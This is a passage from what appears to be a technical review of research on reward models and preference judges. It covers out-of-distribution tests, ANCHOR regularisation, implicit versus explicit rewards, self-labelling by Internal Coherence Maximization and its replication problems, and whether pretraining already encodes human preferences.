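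A few labels from the target task corrected the model's choice in some cases but not in others. In one experiment, LLaMA-30B trained on 650 examples, about six of which came from the target task. When the task was to avoid going along with a user's mistakes, this raised accuracy sharply. Six labels carry at most six bits, too few to teach a model what a mistake is. But the right answers in that dataset correlate perfectly with particular prompts, so the model may have learned that correlation instead. When the task concerned response length, the model still preferred shorter responses even when 10% of its training examples favoured longer ones.

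T has its own weakness, because tuning on the target task may teach the model a new skill. In one set of puzzles, the prompt gives clues about the densities of seven materials, such as "F is denser than G", and asks which is the second most dense. After tuning, LLaMA-7B got 99% of the hard versions right. Clymer and colleagues find this suspiciously good and think tuning may have built a small mechanism for solving these puzzles.

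#### What "zero-shot" meant

The zero-shot rule in GENIES chose the response to which the model assigned the higher average log probability per token, given the instruction, rather than asking the model which response was better. This rule fails in predictable ways. For example, if the instruction asks for a wrong answer, the right answer may still be the more likely text.

Few-shot prompting used the same rule with five examples added in front, and its accuracy across tasks correlated strongly with zero-shot accuracy (0.94). The examples showed the model only good responses, not pairs to choose between, so they were unlikely to teach it to compare. This result is very weak evidence for or against premise 4, the claim that a good prompt is enough. A prompt that explained the task and asked which response was better might have done much better, or LLaMA-30B might have been unable to follow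 it.

In this comparison, tuning was at least as useful for larger models as for smaller ones. As models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the drastic shifts rose faster with tuning than with zero-shot judgment. On the shifts designed to expose particular mistakes, larger models generalised no better than smaller ones.

### Reward models tested on other people's preferences

GENIES mostly tests whether a judge recognises a response that follows instructions. Le and colleagues ran a similar test on preference data, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in the same category. They call this zero-shot transfer because the model sees no examples from the test dataset, but every model in the comparison is tuned.

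Some loss was to be expected, since different annotators may want different things, and the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

With true labels, the models scored 5.22 points lower on average than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. In the full results, the gap averaged about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. People may agree more about what is harmful than about what is helpful, or the helpfulness datasets may differ more in style.

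On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, two models scored higher after training on another dataset's labels than on its own, the reverse of the usual pattern. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF's true labels and 96.5% after training on those of RAIL, a smaller dataset built on criteria for responsible AI. Qwen3-8B scored 88.1% and 95.3%. The RAIL labels may be cleaner, or they may highlight a feature that PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs obscure. In either case, training on a task's own labels doesn't always show the most a model can do on it, so any ceiling estimated from target data, including T, may be too low.

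#### Staying close to the original model

Le and colleagues suspected that tuning on one dataset damages internal features that would have been useful on others. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reward training and penalises the tuned model for drifting away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × (drift on response A + drift on response B)

Drift is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations on the tokens of a response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested ANCHOR in a weak-to-strong setting, where a model with about a billion parameters labelled the training pairs for one with 8 billion. These are the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

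| Judge | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Strong student, plain tuning on weak labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Strong student, ANCHOR on weak labels | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Strong model, plain tuning on true labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

On Anthropic's pairs, the anchored student did as well with a weak model's labels as the same model did with true labels. Across all the shifts, anchored students scored 5.45 points below models trained on the test dataset's own labels, compared with 6.37 points below for plain tuning on weak labels. Training on true labels from the original dataset still left a gap of 5.22 points, so better labels from that dataset would have raised the anchored students' scores on unfamiliar datasets by only 0.23 points.

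The gain from anchoring fits the view that a model's existing features contain much of what a judge needs and that careless tuning obscures them. But if tuning added nothing, the strongest penalty should have worked best, and it worked worst of the three strengths that the researchers tried. It scored 76.6% on HelpSteer3 and 58.2% on Anthropic's pairs in the setting above. The best student moved a moderate distance from the original.

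Anchoring also failed outright in one case. Qwen3-8B, trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, scored 56.8% on Anthropic's pairs, while its much smaller supervisor scored 59.4%. Training on true labels gave only 58.4%, so mistakes in the supervisor's labels can't explain the failure. The preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators were probably a poor guide to those of Anthropic's annotators.

To test whether the tuned models still contained useful information, Le and colleagues froze them and trained linear probes on HelpSteer3's true labels. On Anthropic's pairs, the probe scored 60.0% with the anchored model and 55.1% with the plainly tuned one. They don't report a probe of the model before reward training, so the anchored model may have gained information or just lost less of it.

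The ANCHOR experiments don't compare tuned judges with untuned ones. The "pretrained" Llama that ANCHOR preserves is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions and produce responses people prefer. Some of the features worth preserving may have come from that tuning.

### Two reward models from one language model

The way a reward model computes its score also affects how well it copes with unfamiliar material. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and the same loss. An explicit reward model applies a trained head u to the internal state h at the end of the response, while an implicit one scores by likelihood, as in direct preference optimisation:

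explicit reward = u · h

implicit reward = β × log(likelihood under the tuned model / likelihood under the original model)

Here β is a fixed constant. To see why the difference matters, suppose that only the explicit model's head is trained. A small training step on one preference pair then changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

If a new response means much the same as the preferred one, the model's internal state for it is probably similar, so its reward rises too, even if the two share no words. Training an implicit reward model instead raises the probability of the particular tokens in the preferred response. This can lower the probability of other words that could have replaced them, and so lower the reward of a paraphrase.

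A small experiment produced this failure. The reward models learned to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, using four handwritten versions of each. Both explicit and implicit models scored 100% on those wordings, even with new statements. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Two of the four language models were base models, so pretraining had already built features that represented the meaning of the responses, and the explicit models could use them.

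Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on UltraFeedback from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The advantage on familiar pairs, about ten points, became a disadvantage of about the same size on mathematics and code. The researchers leave explaining this reversal to future work. The last row measures correctness, so it doesn't show that implicit models are better at judging unfamiliar preferences. Explicit models seem to be better at that. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on one preference dataset at a time and tested them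 on others. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit models won more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit ones were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

Both kinds of reward model start with the same knowledge and are trained on the same labels, so the limits of that knowledge can't explain why one does worse than the other. When a single trained judge fails on a new task, the cause may be how it converts the model's representations into a score.

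Sometimes the labels don't seem to bring out any general sense of quality. When Razin and colleagues trained reward models to tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones, the models reached 97% accuracy on new problems but only about 51% on a mix of chat and code. In the WorldPM experiments, Stack Exchange votes on mathematics answers were a better guide to chat preferences, perhaps because voters also reward clear and complete explanations.

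### Prompted chat models against trained reward models

Recent benchmarks give zero-shot judgment a fairer chance than GENIES did, because they ask a capable model for its verdict. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each general model, one asking it to pick the best of four responses and one asking it to rate each response separately, and kept the better result. Even so, the small trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most parts of the test:

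| Part of RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

Gemini's lead in mathematics makes sense if a judge has to work out the answer. But at judging whether responses stayed on topic, a model with 8 billion parameters beat two of the most capable models of mid-2025 by 12 and 18 points. Those two models could presumably tell an off-topic response from a relevant one, so the gap probably reflects how they applied their knowledge. Newer models may have closed it.

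*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments of long responses, found a similar division. Reward models that output a score did best overall, as on the original RewardBench, but models that write out their verdict did better on reasoning. The models that write verdicts include both general models such as GPT-4o and models tuned for judging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

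A cleaner test of what training contributes is to compare a model with itself, as Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and trained Qwen3-32B to predict which story got more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They then used its choices as labels for smaller judges that reason before giving a verdict. Qwen3-4B agreed with these labels as follows:

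- 60.0% of the time without further training
- 60.7% after training by STaR, a method that teaches a model from its own successful reasoning
- 64.7% after imitating reasoning written by Qwen3-32B
- 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts

For this model and prompt, training added 23 points to the zero-shot score for judging literary taste. The training set had about 21,800 labelled pairs, which is more than enough to teach a model what Reddit voters like, and enough to teach it the quirks of the 32-billion-parameter judge too. Imitating a larger model's reasoning helped much less than learning from verdicts, so poor reasoning was probably not the small judge's main limitation.

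Trained judges did not always keep their advantage when the stories changed. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train a story-writing model, whose output gradually moved away from the human stories on which the judges had trained. They measured the writer's Elo rating through head-to-head comparisons decided by the 32-billion-parameter judge. With the trained reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 it had at that point with the untrained version of the same judge. Trained judges that answered without reasoning kept their lead throughout, although they had been less accurate on the human stories. The judge that decided the ratings was trained only on human stories, so the ratings may be unreliable for machine-written ones.

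#### Why a prompted chat model is not an untuned baseline

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and the Qwen3 model that scored 60.0% had all been extensively tuned, probably on preference data too, before they were tested as zero-shot judges. If such a model matches a trained reward model, the result may show only that two kinds of preference training work equally well.

Earlier tuning affects how well a model judges. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, using the same preference data for both. The two starting models descend from the same base model, but their developers had tuned them differently. The reward models differed in accuracy, and abilities from the earlier tuning appeared to carry over. If the researchers had measured only the accuracy of the finished reward models, they might have credited pretraining with abilities that came from post-training.

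The new labels also mattered. One set of preference data particularly helped with safety and staying on topic, another was better for factual accuracy, and combining the two gave the best average score for every starting model. In mathematics, however, the starting model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat even some built on Llama models ten times the size.

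Base models often can't serve as the baseline because they can't do the task in the required form. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions as judges that apply written criteria. At the sizes tested, the base models could not judge this way at all. The gap between the two versions therefore combined the ability to act as a judge with any knowledge of preferences that tuning had added, and no comparison of this kind could separate them. The researchers decline to interpret the gap as an effect of post-training on knowledge.

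Examples in the prompt can get around base models' trouble with the answer format. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of how far models favour their own responses, used examples to show base models how to judge, but asked tuned models for a verdict directly. When the researchers gave the tuned models examples too, the share of comparisons in which they preferred their own responses changed by at most four percentage points. Tuned models evidently didn't need examples to understand the task, but base models do, so a fair baseline would have to use examples that teach the format without revealing any preferences.

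## Training a judge on the model's own labels

The most direct test of whether tuning teaches preferences or only elicits them is to train a judge on labels the base model generated itself, then compare it with the same model trained on human labels. The model's own labels can teach it the answer format without adding any information about people. If the first judge matches the second, the human labels added little on that task.

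A tie is easier to interpret than a loss, because self-generated labels can also lose by failing to bring out what the model knew.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues generate the labels with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels where the base model can easily predict each one from the others. Labels that all follow one concept, such as helpfulness, should be easier to predict this way than labels that follow no common concept.

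ICM presents each preference pair as a claim, "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the base model labels it True or False. A second claim states the reverse. The algorithm scores a set D of labelled claims as follows:

P(D) = the sum, over all claims, of log(probability of the label, given all the other labelled claims)

I(D) = the number of contradictions between labels

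U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is called *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, the algorithm takes each claim in turn, puts all the others in the prompt with their labels, and records the probability the base model gives that claim's label. I(D) enforces *logical consistency*. For example, A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The weight α balances the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

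They illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that cheating on a program's automatic tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. With invented probabilities, four possible labellings would score as follows:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | U(D) |
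|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 60% | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 30% | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labelling follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second is just as consistent but reverses every label, so the wording of the claims makes it less probable. The third follows no concept.

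The last labelling is useless, yet it gets the best score. A run of identical labels is very easy to predict, and the penalty is too small to make up for that, even though the formula counts each contradictory pair twice (once in each order). Wen and colleagues had this problem in practice, so their search repairs contradictions directly:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
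2. Pick another claim, favouring those with a logical link to claims that already have labels.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds more probable after reading the labelled claims.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest U(D).
5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

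The last step stops the search from getting stuck early. With the researchers' settings, T falls from 10 to about 1.8 over the first 100 steps, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2 drops from 82% to 33%. The search can also revise earlier labels. In a test on common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

The researchers then train the base model on its own labels, either by tuning it or by putting the labels in a long prompt. People still choose the words "helpful and harmless", but they don't label any pairs.

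### Human labels against self-generated labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on preferences using Alpaca, a public dataset of paired replies to users' requests. They used the base model Llama 3.1 70B, with 2,048 training pairs and 933 test pairs. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
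|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompt) | about 50% |
| None (contrast-consistent search on the activations) | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| People | 65.5% |
| The model itself, through ICM | 68.0% |

Without any outside labels, the model gained 18 points over its own zero-shot judgment. This supports premise 1, that pretraining already gives a model a good grasp of preferences, and counts against premise 4, that a good prompt is enough to use it.

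The 2.5-point lead over human labels is weaker evidence because a single person's choice reflects personal taste and mistakes. A majority vote partly removes these, so training on labels from several people per pair might have beaten ICM. The result shows that about 2,000 labels of this quality taught the model no more than it could work out by itself.

The researchers also tested labels that were right as often as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked substantially worse. The model apparently learned more from errors that fitted its own concept than from random ones. We would expect this if the labels mainly pointed to a concept the model already had. It also means that self-labelling is unlikely to correct the concept where it is wrong.

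#### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4, starting from the base model. Thousands of long conversations would not fit in a prompt, so they changed the method. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs, and the researchers divided these into groups. For each group, they tuned a copy of the model on the other groups and used it to relabel that group, then repeated the process. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in.

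The researchers used the final labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A production reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored the two assistants' replies equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good.

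This comparison is fairly indirect. Two unequal reward models can produce equally good assistants, and that seems to have happened here. When Wen and colleagues tested reward models directly on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, the results depended on the model and the number of human labels:

- ICM on 5,000 pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.
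- Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet.

Sonnet did worse with its own labels than with human ones, which is a problem for the view that tuning only brings out what a model already knows, because a stronger model should know more and need human labels less. On two hard test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues find Sonnet's result unsurprising because they think a model's existing abilities limit self-labelling, so good outside labels can beat it. They are in effect accepting that labels can take a judge beyond what it already knew, although a better search than ICM might also have found more of what Sonnet knew.

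### What one random label can do

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. They could not reproduce the original results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. This is a serious reason to doubt ICM as a method, but much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same data.

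On Alpaca, the researchers put a single example pair in the prompt and gave it a random label. The model became much more accurate than with a zero-shot prompt, and came within one point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. Because a random label contains no information about what people prefer, the example can only have shown the model what the task looks like, which is what a fair test of a base model needs. Once the example had made the task clear, correct labels helped almost no further.

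Zero-shot prompting failed earlier partly because the prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space. Llama models normally treat a space as the start of the next word, so text that ends in a space usually continues with a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random examples by more. Premise 4 is therefore better supported than Wen and colleagues' results suggest, as long as a "good prompt" may include an example.

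Making the model's answers consistent also helped a great deal. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that "A is better than B" is true and a 70% chance that "B is better than A" is true. If it judges each claim separately, it answers True to both and gets one wrong. If it has to choose between them, it picks A, which may well be what people prefer. On Alpaca, tuning the model on zero-shot answers corrected in this way worked almost as well as tuning on true labels, so much of what looked like ignorance of human preferences may have been a tendency to answer True.

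*Bootstrapping*, in which the model's answers become the examples in its next prompt, also helped. It added little on Alpaca, where random labels already worked, but more on grade-school mathematics, where the model reached only about 61% with random labels and 68% with true ones. Across the datasets, bootstrapping and consistency together recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many true labels. With tuning, they recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one tuned on true labels. Not all of this improvement came from what the model already knew, because on the misconceptions test the consistency rule used the true answers, as it had in the original ICM experiments.

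#### What happened with 30,000 labels

These results came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. Alpaca and the mathematics dataset both have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Tuning on true labels gained about 10 points. The self-labelling methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data.

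All the methods used the same examples, so the extra accuracy must have come from the labels. The researchers conclude that larger runs "likely teach the model something new". If methods for drawing out knowledge may not use supplied labels, tuning reached much higher accuracy than any of them had.

For preferences, some of the 10 points may have another explanation. More labels average out the mistakes of individual annotators, but they also help a judge learn the quirks of one dataset, which raises its score on a test from the same dataset. The model may also have known more than any of the self-labelling methods could bring out. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger sets. Still, the near-tie at 2,000 labels clearly can't be used to predict the result at 30,000.

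### When a different concept is more salient

ICM rewards any concept the model can apply confidently, even if it isn't the one in the prompt. Suppose a model predicts each "more helpful" label with 80% probability and each "agrees with the user" label with 90%. For 100 claims, the first set of labels has a mutual predictability of about −22 and the second about −11, so the search would settle on agreement, the more salient concept. This dependence on salience also explains why ICM did no better than chance when the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun.

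Shrivastava and colleagues had warned that their datasets contained no concept more salient than the right one. In a follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed this advantage. They tested prompting and probing methods, including bootstrapping and contrast-consistent search, on Llama 3.1 8B. None of the methods tuned the model, and the tasks involved facts and classification instead of preference pairs.

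In one experiment, the model had to say which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was more correct. The researchers added a distraction unrelated to correctness. Most methods lost more than 10 points when the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, and less than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most salient.

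Another experiment used political statements, each with one label for whether it was true and another for whether it was left-wing. Every method gave answers that fitted leaning better than truth when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly all still did when the prompt was about factual correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. With online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual content, even when the prompt was only about sexual content. Bootstrapping avoided this mistake, though it had failed on the political statements.

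#### Approval, truth and what is good for people

Several concepts could explain the same preference labels, including "people would approve of this reply", "this reply is true" and "this reply is good for the user". In most pairs they favour the same reply, because people tend to like true and useful answers. But they can favour different replies when, for example, a user asks for feedback on a business plan that will lose money. Many users would prefer a reply that praises the plan to one that points out the loss, at least at first.

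A judge that tracks approval is suitable if the aim is to predict which reply people will choose. But researchers are interested in self-labelling mainly because it might work where people can't judge reliably, and there approval is the wrong target. The experiment with the professor shows this problem on a small scale, since the model could rely on the mathematics or on an authority's opinion. Human labels don't solve the problem either, because annotators also approve of things that are false or bad for them. But human labels at least tie the judge to what some real people chose, whereas with self-labelling the concept it tracks depends largely on the model.

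Canavan and colleagues set two further challenges, and no method was reliable across all three challenges. One of the two uses training sets in which nearly every example has the same label, such as computer commands that are almost all safe. This imbalance should matter less for preferences, because presenting each pair in both orders gives equal numbers of True and False labels.

In the other challenge, which is more relevant, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good judge would be confident only about the mathematics, but the methods were generally about as confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct. People often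 disagree about which reply is better, and a judge trained on its own confident labels may treat such questions as if they had one right answer.

### Rewards read from a model's output scores

If a base model already contains a judge, it might be possible to calculate the judge's verdicts without any labels, even self-generated ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim to have found a way in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that every model trained to predict the next token contains a reward model, which anyone can read from the scores the model gives to each possible next token.

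Their argument relies on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which watches an expert act and infers what reward the expert must be pursuing. One version of it looks for a function Q(s, a), the long-run value of choosing token a after text s, that makes the expert's choices as probable as possible. Pretraining also makes the tokens in its text as probable as possible. The two problems have the same form, so a model's output scores can serve as Q. The reward for a single token is then

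reward = log p(token | text so far) + V(text so far) − V(text including the token)

Here p is the model's probability, V is the total value that the model's scores imply for continuing from a given text, and a scale constant has been set to 1. When we add up the rewards for a whole response, each V cancels against the next one, except the first:

total reward = log p(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

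Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so V(prompt) doesn't affect the comparison, and the judge picks the response with the higher likelihood. This gives a theoretical justification for the crude method of comparing likelihoods. The formula also covers zero-shot questions, such as whether the answer is correct, if the word "Yes" after the question is treated as the response.

Other papers support the mathematics. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar result for models tuned on example answers, and *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* connects next-token prediction to the same equation from reinforcement learning. The main uncertainty is whether the reward that explains the text is the reward people care about.

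#### The assumptions

Li and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the training text was an expert at pursuing the true reward, in the precise mathematical sense that they chose better tokens more often. For pretraining text, this means assuming that people most often write what people most like to read, which may well be false.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the judge's predicted preferences can be from the true ones:

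error ≤ H × ε / 2

H is the number of tokens in the response, and ε is the largest error in the model's log probability for any token. The error that the proof limits can never exceed 1, so the limit is only informative when H × ε is below 2. At 389 tokens, the average for preferred responses in HelpSteer3, ε has to be below about 0.005, so the model must estimate the expert's probability for every token to within about half a percent. No real language model is likely to be that accurate, so the proof guarantees very little for replies of ordinary length.

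The experiments were more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, with these results:

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reward from output scores | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| The same model, asked to compare the responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

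Reading Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output scores gave much better judgments than asking it directly, and matched a reward model trained on preference pairs. But the model had already been tuned for chat, so its strong chat result may come mostly from that tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that pretraining alone produces a good judge.

Another result in the same paper comes closer to proving a ceiling. If a model trains on its own reward until it is optimal, the new model already maximises the reward read from it, so a second round changes nothing. This limits what a model can gain from its own scores, but not what it could gain from human labels.

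#### The bias towards trivial text

Using likelihood as a reward also pushes a model towards the most predictable wording everywhere, a drawback that Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call *triviality bias* in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. Suppose the next token has three options, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The reward for each is the logarithm of its probability, about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A model that chooses options in proportion to their probabilities earns −1.03 on average, while one that always chooses the most likely option earns −0.69, so training for the highest reward favours the second behaviour.

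To test the likelihood reward directly as a judge, researchers had three AI models pick out the best sentences from 10,000 pieces of writing. The reward gave these sentences an average score of −1.11, slightly worse than the −1.08 it gave ordinary ones. Only 20.7% of the chosen sentences were among the highest-scoring in their piece. A judge of writing ought to be able to tell good sentences from ordinary ones, but this is only indirect evidence about human taste because people did not choose the sentences.

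The likelihood reward still had some value. Wang and colleagues first tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of good writing, then trained it further with this reward. The model's scores from AI judges rose from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long-form writing and from 63.1 to 64.6 for literature and the arts.

Their correction adds a term for how much more likely a token became when the model was tuned on good writing. The term shrinks for tokens to which the tuned model assigns high probability, so it adds little to the reward for clichés. With the correction, the two scores rose to 86.3 and 67.8, and the reward identified 35.8% of the outstanding sentences, up from 20.7%. The extra signal came from comparing the model before and after tuning on thousands of pieces of writing that someone had selected for quality. Those examples had no preference labels, but they still showed the model what good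 writing looks like.

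## Preferences that a model cannot know without being told

A model can label preference pairs for itself only if it already knows what the raters want. Wen and colleagues tested a preference the model could not know by imagining a reader who always prefers poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. A Llama base model with 70 billion parameters then had to pick the better poem in each pair without being told the reader's taste. It used Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another, and did no better than chance.

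The researchers designed the task to be impossible, so the result is no surprise, but it is worth seeing why more pretraining would not have helped. Imagine a second reader who always prefers the poem without the sun. A judge that knows nothing about either reader has to give both of them the same answers, and every answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. So

accuracy for the first reader + accuracy for the second reader = 100%

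If the two readers are equally likely, an untuned judge averages 50% accuracy, however large the model is and however much text it was trained on. Tuning it on a single correct label is enough to identify the reader and raise the average to 100%.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the sun not being salient to the model when it judges a poem's quality. That is probably true, but even if the sun were the most salient thing in every pair, the model would still lack the information to tell whether this reader likes it.

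The same method did very well where pretraining text contained the answer, which suggests that it failed on the poems because the model had no relevant knowledge to bring out. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, a model trained on its own labels identified the man's post 79.7% of the time, compared with 80.5% after training on true labels. People were right about 60% of the time. The method can therefore bring out knowledge that most people don't have, although this task doesn't involve judging preferences.

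### Three kinds of preference fact

Real preference labels are less arbitrary than a preference for the sun. How much of their content a model could already know depends on whose preferences they record.

Some preferences are shared by people in general. For example, frightened people tend to want some acknowledgement before the advice. Pretraining text is full of evidence about such preferences, including thanks, complaints, reviews and arguments. Premise 1, the claim that pretraining teaches a model at least as much about preferences as labels could, is most plausible for these general preferences.

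Labels also record what a particular person or group likes. Pretraining text may cover a film critic's tastes in detail, and it includes a lot of writing by and about large groups such as nationalities and professions, though some groups write far more than others. It contains nothing useful about most private individuals. A model can guess their preferences from what similar people like, but that guess will be wrong for anyone with unusual tastes.

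Finally, labels may record what a developer has decided to reward. Suppose a company wants its assistant to suggest seeing a doctor whenever a user mentions a medicine, and tells its annotators to rate replies that do this higher. A model might predict the rule, since other companies have similar ones, or the rule might be in its training data if the company published it early enough. But general knowledge about people would not be enough to determine the exact rule this company chose.

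All three can also change after the pretraining text is collected. Tastes in AI assistants seem to change fairly slowly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their description still fitted, although most now used AI far more. One wish had become noticeably more common, with the share who wanted personalised guidance rising from 42.2% to 49.8%. A model pretrained on text from 2023 would still be roughly right about these people, but the change could not have been in its pretraining text.

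### Having a concept and knowing who likes it

A defender of the elicitation ceiling can reasonably reply to the sun poems that Llama already had the concept "mentions the sun", so labels would only have identified it as the concept to use. On this view, the untuned model was already equipped to do everything the tuned judge does.

The reply is right that the untuned model already had the concept. However, the model could have used the same concept to judge for the reader who hates the sun. If having the concept counts as knowing that this reader likes such poems, it also counts as knowing that the reader dislikes them, and both can't be true. The model still has to be told which preference the reader has.

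So the reply preserves the claim that preference labels rarely give a model a concept it lacked. But that claim does not limit how well tuning can make a model judge preferences, even though the ceiling was supposed to set such a limit.

Models can also have the right concept but fail to identify it from examples. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine chat models a series of choices by an invented user. In one case, the user always chose an AI legal assistant that avoided harm and sent frequent updates over one that corrected past mistakes and sent few. The user might care more about avoiding harm than about correcting mistakes, or might simply prefer frequent updates. The final question separated these explanations by offering one assistant that avoided harm but sent few updates and another that corrected mistakes and sent many.

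On average, the models chose the option that fitted the user's value only 30% of the time and followed the surface preference the other 70%. The surface preference was one of 20 contrasts, such as formal or informal address. The rate of choosing by value ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

Not all of these answers can fairly be called mistakes, because the examples fitted both explanations perfectly. Forty examples worked no better than a handful because each new one also supported both equally. The 30% therefore measures which explanation the models tend to favour when the evidence fits both equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not give people the same test, so people might have the same tendency.

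In follow-up experiments, instructing the models to follow the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%. But when the researchers named the value that the user put first, the models predicted the user's choice 95% of the time. That test was easier because no examples pointed towards the surface preference. Still, the models clearly understood the values and could recognise them in a description of an assistant, but they needed a sentence telling them which one the user put first.

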